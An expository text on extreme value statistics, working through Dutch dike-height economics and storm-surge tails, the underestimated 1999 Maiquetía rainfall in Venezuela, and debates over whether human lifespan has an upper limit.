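A 1-in-10,000-year flood has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring within a century. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what a flood would destroy and what a higher dike would cost. Van Dantzig turned this trade-off into a calculation that relies heavily on the exponential tail.

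Suppose that a flood above the present safe level has probability p₀ a year and would destroy property worth V. Raising the dikes by X metres costs a fixed sum I₀ plus k for each metre. With a tail scale β, it also multiplies the flood probability by e^(−X/β). If r is the yearly interest rate, a fund that could pay for all expected future losses would have to hold p₀V·e^(−X/β)/r. The total cost is then

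I₀ + kX + (p₀V/r)·e^(−X/β).

It is lowest when one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves in expected losses, which gives

X = β·log(p₀V/(r·k·β)).

At this height, the remaining expected loss is k·β, which equals the cost of raising the dike by one more tail scale (0.34 metres at Hook of Holland). Raising it by that much would still be a mistake, because it would remove only 63 per cent of the remaining loss.

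For the densely populated centre of Holland, Van Dantzig's more cautious calculation assumed a flood probability of 0.0038 a year at a safe level of 4.25 metres, property worth 10 billion guilders and a cost of 42 million guilders per metre of added height. He doubled the property value to allow for human lives and other losses without a price, subtracted economic growth from the interest rate to get 2 per cent, and used a slightly larger tail scale of 0.385 metres. The formula then gives a rise of 2.1 metres, to about 6.35 metres. After allowing for the dikes to sink by a metre a century, he reached 6.73 metres. He thought this combination of assumptions too pessimistic and considered about 6 metres safe enough.

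The economic optimum was about a metre higher than the committee's basic level. On the line for the selected storms, the probability that the sea exceeds 6 metres in a given year is about 8 in a million, so this recommendation required extrapolating even further beyond the data.

The 1960 analysis also compared the costs of choosing the wrong height. Building a dike 0.92 metres too high wastes the cost of 0.61 metres of dike, whereas building it 0.92 metres too low adds expected losses equal to the cost of 3.94 metres, after subtracting the savings on construction. This is a reason to prefer a high forecast when the shape of the tail is in doubt. Van Dantzig thought friction would eventually make very high floods rarer than the line implies, but he saw no sign of this in the data, where the highest floods tended to lie above the line.

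Later economists corrected part of Van Dantzig's solution, which restores the same flood probability each time the dikes are raised. Eijgenraam, in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, shows that a growing economy should control the expected yearly loss instead, so the flood probability has to fall as the property behind a dike becomes more valuable. A later model for optimizing Dutch dike heights still uses the exponential law to calculate flood probability from dike height.

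### Estimating the shape

The Delta Committee's mathematicians fixed the shape parameter at zero. In the 1980s Laurens de Haan, whose theorem with Balkema underlies threshold methods, worked on estimating it. *Fighting the arch–enemy with mathematics* (de Haan, 1990) describes the research on safe heights for the Dutch sea dikes. *On the Estimation of the Extreme-Value Index and Large Quantile Estimation* (Dekkers and de Haan, 1989) examines Pickands's estimator and derives a confidence interval for extreme quantiles when the shape is unknown.

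Pickands' estimator needs only three of the order statistics:

γ̂ = log₂((x_k − x_2k)/(x_2k − x_4k)).

In an exponential tail, each halving of the number of exceedances raises the level by the same amount, so the ratio is about 1 and the estimate is about zero. In a heavy tail, the second step is larger than the first.

The 1960 volume lists the height of every selected storm, so we can apply the estimator to these heights. The 40th, 20th and 10th highest levels are 2.15, 2.38 and 2.66 metres. The successive differences are 0.23 and 0.28 metres, which give an estimated shape of 0.28. Using the 164th, 82nd and 41st highest levels instead gives −0.40. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, because the standard error at a true shape of zero is about 1.8/√k, which is 0.57 for the first estimate (k = 10) and 0.28 for the second (k = 41).

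A more precise check uses all 166 excesses over 1.70 metres. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, and these excesses come very close, with a mean of 0.337 metres and a standard deviation of 0.334 metres. A generalized Pareto distribution that matches both has a shape of −0.01, compared with 0 for an exponential distribution.

Even so, they do not determine the 10,000-year level. The shape estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, so −0.15 and 0.15 are both within about two standard errors of it. With the mean excess held at 0.337 metres, the 1-in-10,000 level is 3.7 metres for a shape of −0.15 and 8.6 metres for a shape of 0.15. The committee fixed the shape at zero, which removed most of the uncertainty and kept its upper limit of 5.62 metres close to its estimate.

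Official re-analyses had the same difficulty. *De basispeilen langs de Nederlandse kust* (Dillingh, de Haan and colleagues, 1993) gave the estimates that the Netherlands used for many years to design and test its coastal defences. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10,000-year level at Hook of Holland runs from 3.1 to 6.9 metres. The interval is centred on the committee's figure of 5.0 metres, but its lower end is implausible because the sea had already passed 3.1 metres in 1894 and 1953. For the western Wadden Sea, in the north, the new levels differed significantly from the committee's.

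*Statistics Of Extreme Stormsurge Levels At Tide-Gauges Along The Dutch Coast* (Dillingh, 1999) describes the re-analysis, which covered five main gauges and compared several extreme value models. As in the 1950s, much of the effort went into preparing the records so that the observations were independent and came from one distribution. Later work on the southern North Sea also suggests that sea levels there follow a Gumbel distribution.

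### Simulated centuries of weather

In *The reliability of extreme surge levels, estimated from observational records*, Van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh of KNMI measured how unreliable a forecast from a single century of records can be. They simulated 5,336 years of weather with a global circulation model and used a simple surge model to convert the winds into surges at Delfzijl, a port in the north-east of the Netherlands. They divided the simulation into 46 periods of 116 years, each about as long as a real tide record, and estimated the 10,000-year surge from each period separately. For these estimates they fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, which does not assume the shape of the tail in advance.

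The 46 estimates ranged from 4.5 to 17 metres, with a median of 8.5. All the periods came from the same simulated climate, so chance alone produced the differences. A country's real record gives only one such estimate, with no way to tell where in the range it falls.

The test gives stronger evidence about how much the estimates vary than about the true surge at Delfzijl, because the evidence about the surge depends on how realistic the two models are. The test also does not show how well a straight line, with the shape parameter fixed at zero, would have performed. Such forecasts vary less, but they all share any bias caused by curvature in the tail.

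In *Improving 10⁴-year surge level estimates*, van den Brink, Können and colleagues (2004) used old seasonal forecasts as a more realistic substitute for the missing record. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs each seasonal forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs soon diverge, so each simulates a season of weather that could have happened. The archived runs from 1987 to 2004 total nearly 1,600 years.

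Van den Brink's thesis, *Extreme winds and sea-surges in climate models*, reports that this archive reduces the statistical uncertainty in the 10,000-year surge by a factor of four, as the square-root rule predicts for 16 times as much data as a century of measurements. The longer record also shortens the extrapolation, from a factor of about 100 to about six. The thesis describes the forecasts as highly suitable for this purpose because of their fine resolution and more complete physics. It also applies them to other problems, such as how often the storm-surge barrier that protects Rotterdam will have to close.

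Simulating more years reduces sampling error but not errors in the model. If a model makes the strongest storms too weak, 10,000 simulated years will give a precise but wrong estimate of the flood level. For instance, one pairing of a regional climate model with a surge model produces water levels systematically lower than measured levels. The gap widens for rarer events and is especially large at Hook of Holland. Measurements can reveal such a bias at moderate levels, but correcting it at the 10,000-year level again requires extrapolation.

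### The present standards

For decades, Dutch law required dikes to withstand a water level with a set yearly probability of being exceeded, from 1 in 1,250 along the upper reaches of the Rhine and Meuse to 1 in 10,000 in the most densely populated areas of the west. Since 2017 the law has instead limited the probability of flooding for each stretch of dike. This is harder to estimate, because waves can cause a flood even when the still water level is well below the top of the dike, and the calculation must include uncertainty about the water level and the strength of the dike.

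The change has made the extrapolation longer. Checking the strictest requirements means estimating water levels with return periods of at least ten million years. The newest archive of seasonal forecasts contains more than 8,000 simulated years for each location, which is nearly the 10,000 years of the Delta Committee's original target. Reaching ten million years from there still requires extrapolating by a factor of about 1,200, compared with 160 for the committee's line.

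Dutch researchers are therefore working on both the shape of the tail and longer simulations. They have compared the exponential and generalized Pareto tails with de Valk's log-GW tail and related models, using high tides and surges from 21 coastal gauges.

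## The 1999 rainfall in Venezuela: a Gumbel fit that failed

On 15 December 1999 the rain gauge at Maiquetía airport, on the Caribbean coast of Venezuela, recorded 410.4 millimetres of rain. The largest daily total there since 1961 had been about 140 millimetres. A Gumbel distribution fitted to the earlier yearly maxima gives a day that wet a return period of 17.6 million years.

The rain came after an unusually wet fortnight. Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, list daily totals of 120, 410.4 and 290 millimetres for the three days of the storm, or about 820 in all. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, give a three-day total of about 911 millimetres. The two papers agree on the 410 millimetres of the 15th but differ on the neighbouring days. Landslides and debris flows devastated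 the coastal state of Vargas. Statistical studies put the deaths at about 30,000, though some estimates are as low as 10,000.

### The Gumbel fit

Maiquetía has yearly rainfall maxima from 1951 and daily totals from 1961. The published daily series, described in R Documentation's *Maiquetia Daily Rainfall*, contains 14,244 values up to the end of 1999. The Gumbel fit used only the 48 yearly maxima before 1999 and estimated the location and scale by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed maxima most probable. This fit uses every yearly maximum, including those from dry years, whereas a least-squares line through the largest observations uses only the top k. Both methods set the shape parameter to zero.

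*A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) reports the return period but not the fitted parameters, which we can roughly reconstruct. *Extreme limit distribution of truncated models for daily rainfall* (Hernández, Guenni and Sansó) fits a generalized extreme value distribution to all 49 maxima, including 1999, and estimates a location of 49.0 millimetres. With that location, a Gumbel distribution must have a scale of about 21.7 millimetres to give the reported return period of 17.6 million years.

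On this reconstruction, the 100-year level is about 149 millimetres. The old record of 140 millimetres has a return period of about 66 years, which is normal for the largest of 48 yearly values. Süveges and Davison likewise note that no diagnostic had indicated a bad fit. But each tenfold drop in frequency adds only 50 millimetres, so under this fit 410 millimetres is more than 100,000 times rarer than 140.

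### Re-analysing the earlier record

Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, asked whether a better analysis of the same history would have made the disaster look less improbable. They estimated the shape parameter, allowed for uncertainty in all the parameters, used the daily totals and let the tail vary with the season. Sisson and colleagues report the results of these changes and some intermediate steps. All the figures below exclude the 1999 event.

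| Data and model | Parameter uncertainty | Return period of 410.4 mm (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly maxima, Gumbel | ignored | 17,600,000 |
| Yearly maxima, Gumbel | included | 2,170,000 |
| Yearly maxima, shape estimated | ignored | 4,280 |
| Yearly maxima, shape estimated | included | 660 |
| Daily totals, same tail all year | included | 260 |
| Daily totals, two seasons | included | 130.5 |

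Estimating the shape makes by far the largest difference, a factor of about 4,100. The tail doesn't have to be very heavy for this to happen. With the location of 49 millimetres and a scale between 20 and 22, a shape of 0.15 to 0.17 gives a return period of 4,280 years.

The rows that include parameter uncertainty come from a Bayesian analysis, which, like Johnston's predictive distribution, averages over the possible parameters instead of choosing one set. The sets with the shortest return periods dominate this average. If half the weight is on a return period of 100 years and half on 100 million years, the averaged annual probability is 1 in 200. Including uncertainty shortens the return period about eightfold when the shape is fixed at zero and six- or sevenfold when it is free. Even with this uncertainty included, the Gumbel analysis gives a return period of more than two million years,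 because it assigns no weight to any shape other than zero.

The daily model uses every total above a threshold. It divides the year into two seasons with separate tails and estimates when each season begins. Sisson and colleagues later let the number of seasons vary, giving one season and two seasons the same prior probability of 0.37. The data up to 1998 reduced the probability of one season to practically zero and raised that of two to 0.87. Allowing for seasons halves the return period, from 260 to about 130 years.

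Coles, Pericchi and Sisson (2003), in *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling*, conclude that the event was "extreme, but not implausible given the historical evidence". Their results are broadly similar for rain accumulated over several days, which matters because heavy rain on successive days made the disaster worse.

### A heavier tail or different kinds of storm

Süveges and Davison found that the answer depends heavily on the threshold. They fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the rain from December to April, the season of the disaster, and kept only the largest value from each cluster of wet days. They used two thresholds, the levels that daily rainfall exceeds on 3 per cent and 1 per cent of days. Standard errors are in brackets.

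| Data | Share of days above the threshold | Shape | Scale (mm) | Return period of 410.4 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 1999 | 3% | 0.27 (0.14) | 14.8 (2.4) | 600 years |
| Before December 1999 | 1% | −0.03 (0.14) | 26.6 (5.3) | 30 million years |
| Including December 1999 | 3% | 0.50 (0.15) | 12.6 (2.2) | 65 years |
| Including December 1999 | 1% | 0.27 (0.15) | 25.1 (5.2) | 300 years |

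Neither fit to the earlier data looked poor on the usual diagnostic plots. Theory favours the higher threshold, but that fit implies that the disaster was practically impossible. A straight line, with the shape set to zero and the scale matched to the average excess over the higher threshold, would have done little better, giving a return period of the order of a million years.

The higher-threshold fit's estimate of 30 million years is also very uncertain. Raising the shape parameter by one standard error, to 0.11, with the scale unchanged, reduces the return period to a few thousand years. Chance could therefore explain much of the disagreement between the fits at the two thresholds.

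Süveges and Davison suggest another explanation, that the record mixes several kinds of storm. Rainfall from convective storms, from cold fronts and from winds forced over mountains may each have a different tail. If rainfall from a common kind of storm has a light tail and rainfall from a rarer kind has a heavy one, the estimated shape parameter can change with the threshold, as it does here.

Extrapolating a straight line can fail when a rainfall record mixes two kinds of storm, even if neither kind has a heavy tail. Suppose that 3.7 ordinary storms a year bring more than 27 millimetres of rain in a day, exceeding that level by 20 millimetres on average. A second kind of storm exceeds it only once in 20 years, but by 80 millimetres on average, and both kinds have exactly exponential tails. In 48 years the gauge would record about 178 ordinary storms above the threshold and two or three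 of the second kind. The line for ordinary storms gives 410.4 millimetres a return period of 57 million years, but the second kind reaches that level about once in 2,400 years.

In this example, the shape parameter is zero for each kind of storm and for the mixture, whose far tail follows the rarer kind. Even with the correct shape, the analyst's estimate would be off by a factor of more than 20,000, because nearly all the data come from storms that do not cause disasters. The Dutch researchers faced a milder version of this problem when they separated dangerous storms from ordinary tides.

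Süveges and Davison developed the idea further in *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* (2012), which explains the record as a mixture of types of rainfall cluster whose proportions change with the season. According to the review *Dragon-kings* (2012), the model sorts the events since 1961 into three types. The 1999 storm belongs to a type made up of relatively long rainy periods with a heavy tail, while the other large events came from local convection. Because the classification includes the 1999 storm, it is better at explaining the disaster than it would have been at predicting it.

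The data clearly reject a single tail for the whole year, and the comparison of return periods shows that ignoring uncertainty cannot by itself explain the failure. But there are too few dangerous storms to determine whether they have a heavy tail or just a larger scale. A longer record would help, as would meteorological evidence about which storms should be grouped together.

### Whether anyone could have expected it

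If the return period was 4,280 years, the chance of such a day within 50 years was about 1 per cent. At 660 years it was 7 per cent, and at 130.5 years it was 32 per cent. Sisson and colleagues give this last figure as around one third. That figure is an upper limit, because the calculation treats the 50 years as independent although they share the same unknown parameters. If the tail is lighter than average, it is lighter in every year.

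The analysts also designed the two-season model after the disaster, so leaving 1999 out of the data does not remove the influence of knowing about it. Sisson and colleagues admit that a Bayesian analysis with a free shape parameter will generally give more cautious answers than the alternatives, so its shorter return period does not by itself prove that it is more accurate.

A simpler analysis by Belzile and Davison gave less alarming estimates. It used the 142 daily totals above 27 millimetres from 1961 to November 1999, without separating the seasons. The estimated median of the highest daily total in 50 years was 148 millimetres, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 109 to 247. A method that is more accurate for small samples gave an interval from 120 to 261. These intervals are for the median, not the full range of possible maxima, so a 410-millimetre day does not contradict them,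 though a planner who saw them would probably not have prepared for one.

The daily series did not include the floods of February 1951, when Maiquetía reportedly had 282 millimetres of rain over consecutive days and El Infiernito, a station in the mountains between Maiquetía and Caracas, recorded 529 millimetres in a single day. Rainfall in the mountains need not match rainfall at the coast, but a day wetter than 15 December 1999 had occurred nearby within the previous half-century, which was good reason to distrust a return period in the millions of years.

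Including the disaster in the data can instead exaggerate the risk, because it is the event that prompted the study, as the 1953 flood was in the Dutch record. Belzile and Davison corrected for this by assuming that data collection would have stopped at the first daily total above 282 millimetres. They rejected the hypothesis that the median 50-year maximum exceeds 410.4 millimetres (p-value about 0.02). The median 50-year maximum has a return period of about 73 years, so the 65-year return period that Süveges and Davison obtained from the lower threshold, with the disaster included, is probably too short.

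The station was also studied because its rainfall was unusual, which affects how surprising the event should seem. Among 15,000 rain gauges worldwide, a level with a return period of 4,280 years should be exceeded at some gauge three or four times a year on average. Chance could therefore explain a 4,280-year event at one of them, but it could not plausibly explain a 17.6-million-year event, which should occur somewhere among those gauges only about once in 1,200 years. The historical data showed that such a disaster was credible, but not whether its return period was closer to a hundred years or several thousand.

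### The dispute over rainfall tails

Hydrologists had a theoretical reason for using the Gumbel distribution. *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) explains that daily rainfall did not seem to have a power-law tail, so its maxima should tend to the Gumbel limit. It also notes that several researchers had found the distribution to underestimate extreme rainfall.

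Demetris Koutsoyiannis challenged the practice in 2004, using 169 records from around the world, each 100 to 154 years long. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2013) returned to it with far more data in *The battle of extreme value distributions*. They argued that maxima approach the Gumbel limit too slowly for it to be useful, since a year has at most 366 daily totals, many of them zero.

They demonstrate this with a generalized gamma distribution matched to a typical station with 87 rainy days a year. The distribution is in the Gumbel domain of attraction, but a shape of 0.10 describes its yearly maxima better than a shape of zero. With their published parameters, the Gumbel fit gives a 10,000-year daily rainfall of 257 millimetres, and the fit with a free shape gives 350. The true value is roughly 330 to 345 millimetres. The Gumbel fit is too low because the tail scale drifts slowly, as it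 does for the lognormal distribution.

The main part of their study fits a generalized extreme value distribution to yearly maxima from 15,137 stations, with records of 40 to 163 years. The estimated shape parameter averages 0.09 and is positive at about 80 per cent of stations. The estimate also depends on the length of the record.

| Record length | Stations | Mean shape | Standard deviation | Share with positive shape |
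|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 years | 1,161 | 0.077 | 0.141 | 72% |
| 71–80 years | 1,467 | 0.103 | 0.112 | 84% |
| 121 years or more | 480 | 0.116 | 0.088 | 91% |

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis isolated the effect of record length by cutting 5,049 long records into pieces of 10 to 115 years and fitting each piece separately. The average shape rose with length along a smooth curve, which they extrapolated to a limit of 0.114. They estimate that the true shape varies between places with a standard deviation of only 0.045, so most of the variation in short records is sampling error. When a record suggests a negative shape, they recommend replacing it with zero or, for greater safety, 0.114.

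These limiting values are extrapolations too, but other work supports the concern about short records. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2014), in *Rainfall extremes*, provide formulae that correct the shape estimated from threshold excesses for record length, because short records otherwise lead to systematic underestimates of extreme rainfall. Estimating the shape does not remove all systematic error, however. Marani and Ignaccolo (2015), in *A metastatistical approach to rainfall extremes*, found such errors in both Gumbel fits and fits with an estimated shape, using simulations based on three centuries of rainfall at Padua.

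The best argument for keeping the Gumbel distribution is that a shape parameter estimated from a short record can be very wrong. At San Juan in Puerto Rico, Sisson and colleagues estimated a shape of 0.24 from 35 yearly maxima, with a standard error of 0.20. Their Bayesian analysis put the 100-year daily rainfall at 416 millimetres, compared with 232 from the Gumbel fit, and the 1,000-year level at more than 1,400. They concede that hydrologists might consider such a level physically unrealistic, and that engineers cannot always afford to build for very cautious estimates.

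The instability of short records is a good reason to fix the shape, but the global survey supports fixing it at 0.114 rather than zero. For a 48-year record, the length of Maiquetía's, the survey's fitted curves imply that an estimated shape has a root-mean-square error of about 0.12. The Gumbel assumption, which sets the shape to zero everywhere, has about the same error because the true values centre on 0.114. For shorter records it is more accurate than estimating the shape, but its errors nearly always lead to underestimates of extreme rainfall. Fixing the shape at 0.114 would reduce the root-mean-square error to 0.045.

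At Maiquetía, a shape of 0.114 with the location of 49 millimetres and a scale of 20 to 22 gives the 1999 rainfall a return period of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 years. That is about a thousand times shorter than the Gumbel figure but still much longer than the 130 years from the seasonal model. Using a typical rainfall tail corrects most of the error, but any further reduction has to come from evidence about Maiquetía itself, such as its seasons, its different kinds of storm and the flood of 1951.

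## Ages of the oldest people: forecasting a record as the population grows

When log survival is plotted against age, the slope is minus the death rate. If the death rate stops rising at very high ages, the tail is exponential, and extending the line gives a forecast of how the record age will rise as more people grow old. Researchers who make such forecasts fit the tail by maximum likelihood to everyone above a chosen age, not by least squares to the k oldest people. Other researchers, using much larger samples, have concluded that human life has an upper limit.

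### A constant death rate

Demographers call the death rate at an exact age the *hazard*, h. Over a short interval, someone who has survived so far dies with probability h times the length of the interval. If the hazard is constant, then

log S(x) = −h·x,

where x is the number of years lived beyond some starting age, and the tail scale β is 1/h. The chance of surviving another year is e^(−h), whatever age the person has already reached. If that chance is one half, h is 0.69 and the tail scale is 1.44 years.

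Suppose N people reach 110 and about half of the survivors die each year. Then about N/2 reach 111, N/4 reach 112, and one reaches 110 + log₂N. That age is 120 for 1,000 people, 121 for 2,000 and 130 for a million, so each doubling of N adds one year. The record varies around this age, following a Gumbel distribution. For 1,000 people, its median is 120.5 and its middle 90 per cent runs from 118.4 to 124.3.

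The hazard rises at most adult ages. Benjamin Gompertz proposed in 1825 that it grows exponentially with age, and his curve still fits well up to about 80. A Gompertz tail has no upper limit, but its log survival function bends downwards, so the record rises only as log log N. Suppose the hazard is 0.7 per year at age 110. The age that one in 300,000 of the people who reach 110 will survive to is 128 if the hazard stays constant, but only 120 if it keeps rising by 10 per cent a year. With the rising hazard, doubling the number of people adds about four months to that age. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the hazard levels off, even if life has no fixed limit.

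### Survival after 110

Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, studied *supercentenarians*, people who reach 110, using the International Database on Longevity. They kept the 566 deaths whose ages had passed the most thorough checks. The estimated tail scale was 1.34 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.22 to 1.46, which gives a 47 per cent chance of surviving each further year. (Their abstract mistakenly gives 47 per cent as the chance of dying.)

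When they fitted a generalized Pareto distribution instead, the shape was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.06, and a test did not reject an exponential tail (p-value 0.21). They detected no differences between women and men, between regions, or between earlier and later deaths. Raising the starting age as far as 112 did not change the conclusions.

That interval is too wide to exclude a limit. If the average excess over 110 stays at 1.34 years, a shape of −0.03 implies a limit of about 156, but a shape of −0.12 implies one of 122.5. That is almost exactly the longest verified lifespan, 122 years and 164 days, reached by Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997. In *Is there a cap on longevity?*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis with 1,038 supercentenarians. They estimated a shape of −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.05, whose lower end implies a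 limit of about 131.

Calment lived three years longer than anyone else in the 2017 data. Rootzén and Zholud calculate a 5 per cent chance that the longest of 566 exponential lifetimes would exceed hers. The median for the longest lifetime is 119.0 years, close to the runner-up's age.

### The age at which the hazard levels off

Few people reach 110, so Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018), in *The Plateau of Human Mortality*, studied deaths from age 105. They used individually checked records for all 3,836 residents of Italy who were at least that old at some time between 2009 and 2015. For Italian women born in 1904, the hazard of death rose by about 10 per cent a year between ages 65 and 80. Continuing that curve would give a hazard of 0.92 at 105 and 1.5 at 110. Barbi and colleagues instead estimated a constant hazard of 0.645 from 105 onwards. When they allowed the hazard to keep rising,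 the estimated increase was 1.3 per cent a year, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

One explanation for such a plateau is selection. Frailer people die earlier, so the average hazard can level off among survivors even if each person's risk keeps rising. Rootzén and Zholud doubt this explanation because the mix of frail and robust people should differ between countries and periods, yet they found no such differences in survival after 110.

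About 90 per cent of the observation time in Barbi and colleagues' data comes from people younger than 108, so their test is weak beyond that age. *Human mortality at extreme age* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) combined the Italian records with French ones and estimated the shape for a series of starting ages. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Starting age | People, Italy | Shape, Italy | People, France | Shape, France |
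|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 3,836 | −0.05 (0.02) | 9,808 | −0.06 (0.01) |
| 106 | 1,874 | −0.07 (0.03) | 5,026 | −0.04 (0.01) |
| 107 | 947 | −0.02 (0.04) | 2,471 | −0.04 (0.02) |
| 108 | 415 | −0.01 (0.06) | 1,208 | −0.02 (0.03) |
| 110 | 88 | 0.12 (0.17) | 241 | 0.05 (0.08) |

The hazard still seems to rise slightly at 105 and 106, and an exponential tail becomes adequate at about 108. The data for England and Wales are inconsistent with an exponential tail starting at 108, but not with one starting at 109. Raising the starting age by a year removes about half the sample.

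### Two arguments for a limit

Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (2016) that human lifespan has a fixed maximum and that the age at death of the world's oldest person had not risen since the 1990s. According to Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Maximum human lifespan has already been reached, Einstein researchers conclude* (2016), the highest age at death each year in France, Japan, Britain and the United States rose from the 1970s and levelled off around 1995. The researchers put the average maximum at 115, treated Calment as an outlier, and estimated the chance of anyone in the world reaching 125 in a given year at less than 1 in 10,000.

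Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan (2019), in *Limits to human life span through extreme value theory*, made a stronger statistical case. Laurens de Haan also worked on the Dutch sea dikes. The three researchers used the ages at death of about 285,000 Dutch residents who died between 1986 and 2015 aged 92 or more, and argued that thousands of old people provide better evidence than the few oldest. They found a finite limit for both sexes, with no upward trend. Tilburg University (2017) had announced estimates of 115.7 years for women and 114.1 for men from an earlier analysis of 75,000 deaths.

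The lack of a trend is weaker evidence than it sounds. The number of Dutch people reaching 95 almost tripled over the period. If the number reaching extreme ages also tripled, and each of them had a one-in-two chance of surviving another year, the expected yearly maximum would rise by only 1.6 years. Yearly maxima would vary around their trend with a standard deviation of about 1.9 years. A trend fitted to 30 of them would therefore have a standard error of about 1.1 years over the whole period, so chance could easily hide the rise.

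### Lifetimes cut off by the sampling window

Yearly maxima also depend on how many deaths the data contain. Dong and his colleagues combined countries whose records covered different years, and Rootzén and Zholud found that the number of supercentenarian deaths in the combined data varied from 0 to 42 a year. The yearly maximum fell after 1995 because the data contained fewer deaths. With a tail scale of 1.35 years, the expected maximum age is 115.8 for 42 deaths and 114.0 for ten. The average maximum of 115 needs no biological explanation either, since it is the expected maximum for about 23 deaths.

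In *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, Newman and Easteal (2017) also objected to the varying sample sizes, and to rounding errors and a mistake with logarithms of zero. After correcting these problems, they found that the limit had risen over time. In an interview for PBS's *The age plateau*, Vijg maintained that a constant death rate does not refute his paper, because people that old are still very close to death.

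The sampling window can also distort the data on individual lifetimes. The longevity database typically includes only people who died between two dates, a restriction statisticians call *truncation*. Someone who turned 110 a year before the closing date appears only if they died within that year, while someone who turned 110 five years before the opening date appears only if they lived to at least 115.

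Rootzén and Zholud correct for it by comparing each lifetime only with those that could have entered the data. If f is the probability density of the excess lifetime and F the probability of dying by a given excess age, a person who lived x years past 110 contributes

f(x) / (F(b) − F(a))

to the likelihood, where a and b are the shortest and longest excess lifetimes that the window would have recorded for that person. Without this correction, the Japanese data appeared to have a limit of 116.0 years. With it, they were compatible with an exponential tail.

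A growing population makes the problem worse, because more people turn 110 near the end of the window, and the data include them only if they die before it closes. Suppose the true tail scale is 1.44 years and the number of people reaching 110 grows by about 7 per cent a year. An analyst who ignores truncation will still see a straight line, but with a tail scale of 1.31 years. The error would lower the forecast for the longest-lived of 300,000 people by more than a year and a half.

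Using only birth cohorts in which everyone has died only partly solves the problem. Belzile and colleagues point out in their review that a cohort qualifies only if none of its members lived past the closing date, so the selection favours shorter lives. They also criticize the Dutch analysis for grouping people by year of death and ignoring truncation.

### The starting age

The Dutch result probably has more to do with the ages in the dataset than with truncation. According to Belzile and colleagues, 97 per cent of the people in it died at 101 or younger, when the hazard was still rising. A generalized Pareto distribution can represent a rising hazard only with a negative shape parameter, which implies an upper limit on lifespan.

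The Gompertz curve shows how misleading such a limit can be, because the curve itself has no limit. If its hazard grows at rate b per year, the generalized Pareto distribution that matches the hazard's level and slope at age u has a limit of u + 1/b. With b = 0.1, the implied limit is always ten years above the matching age, so a match at 95 gives 105 and a match at 105 gives 115. The false limit comes from applying the penultimate approximation too far from the matching age.

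The Dutch data show signs of the same effect. When Belzile and colleagues re-analysed them with truncation included, the estimated shape rose steadily with the starting age. They could reject a single shape for all ages above 98 or above 101, but not above 104. Combining several countries, they estimated the limit from three starting ages:

| Starting age | Estimated limit | 95 per cent confidence interval |
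|---|---|---|
| 105 | about 135 | 131 to 143 |
| 108 | about 147 | 133 to more than 180 |
| 110 | above 180, if there is one | 131 to no upper bound |

Whether the data appear to contain a limit therefore depends on the starting age. More recent register data on all residents of Belgium and the Netherlands aged 90 or over, from 1995 to 2022, again point to a finite limit. Here too, it is unclear whether the tail can be inferred from the ages that dominate the sample.

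The case against a limit near 115 is strong. Even the 2017 database contained ten verified people who had lived longer than that. In simulations, the pooled Italian, French and international data had a 99 per cent chance of revealing a limit of 125, an 88 per cent chance for a limit of 130 and a 72 per cent chance for a limit of 135. The data could easily have failed to reveal a limit in the high 130s.

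### False ages

A few false ages can badly distort the top of a sample. Suppose 1,000 people truly reach 110 and half of the survivors die each year, so about one reaches 120. If 1 per cent of the records add ten years to the age at death, the data will also contain ten deaths falsely recorded at 120 or above. The average excess over 110 rises by only a tenth of a year, but a line through the ten highest ages would be fitted almost entirely to errors. Choosing the highest recorded ages favours overstated ones, much as choosing the highest estimated elicitation probabilities favours estimates that are too high by chance.

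Saul Newman argued in 2018 that rare, random errors of this kind could have produced the Italian plateau even if the true hazard kept rising. Kenneth Wachter, one of the researchers behind the Italian study, replied in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* (2018) that Newman's argument used a hypothetical model, not the Italian records, and that the model needs implausibly high error rates at extreme ages. The researchers had birth certificates for people over 110, and the way Italy registered births rules out the clerical errors that Newman assumed.

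This reply is convincing for Italian supercentenarians, but less so for countries with weaker checks. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* adds that the plateau may not be universal, citing Dennis Feehan's finding that the Gompertz curve fitted old-age deaths reasonably well in Sweden and the Netherlands but poorly in France and Italy.

Record-holders also attract more attention than other old people, so a list can contain too many of them even if every age is correct. The longevity database's compilers try to avoid this by checking younger and older supercentenarians with equal effort. The Gerontology Research Group's list has no such sampling plan, and Rootzén and Zholud found that its ages did not follow the same distribution as the database's.

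Calment's age is disputed. *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997* challenges her identity. Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, consider the evidence against her weak, and their results hardly change without her. In a sample of 566, removing her lowers the average excess by about 0.02 years. If her age were false, however, the record would drop to 119.

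### Forecasts of the record

A forecast of the record depends on both the tail scale and the number of people who will reach 110. Rootzén and Zholud forecast the highest age at death in western Europe, North America and Japan between 2018 and 2042. They projected 2,974 supercentenarian deaths if the past rise continued in a straight line, and 18,717 if it was exponential. They concluded that the highest age would probably fall between 119 and 128. With their tail scale, the chance that someone beats Calment's record in that period is 24 per cent under the lower projection of deaths and 82 per cent under the higher one.

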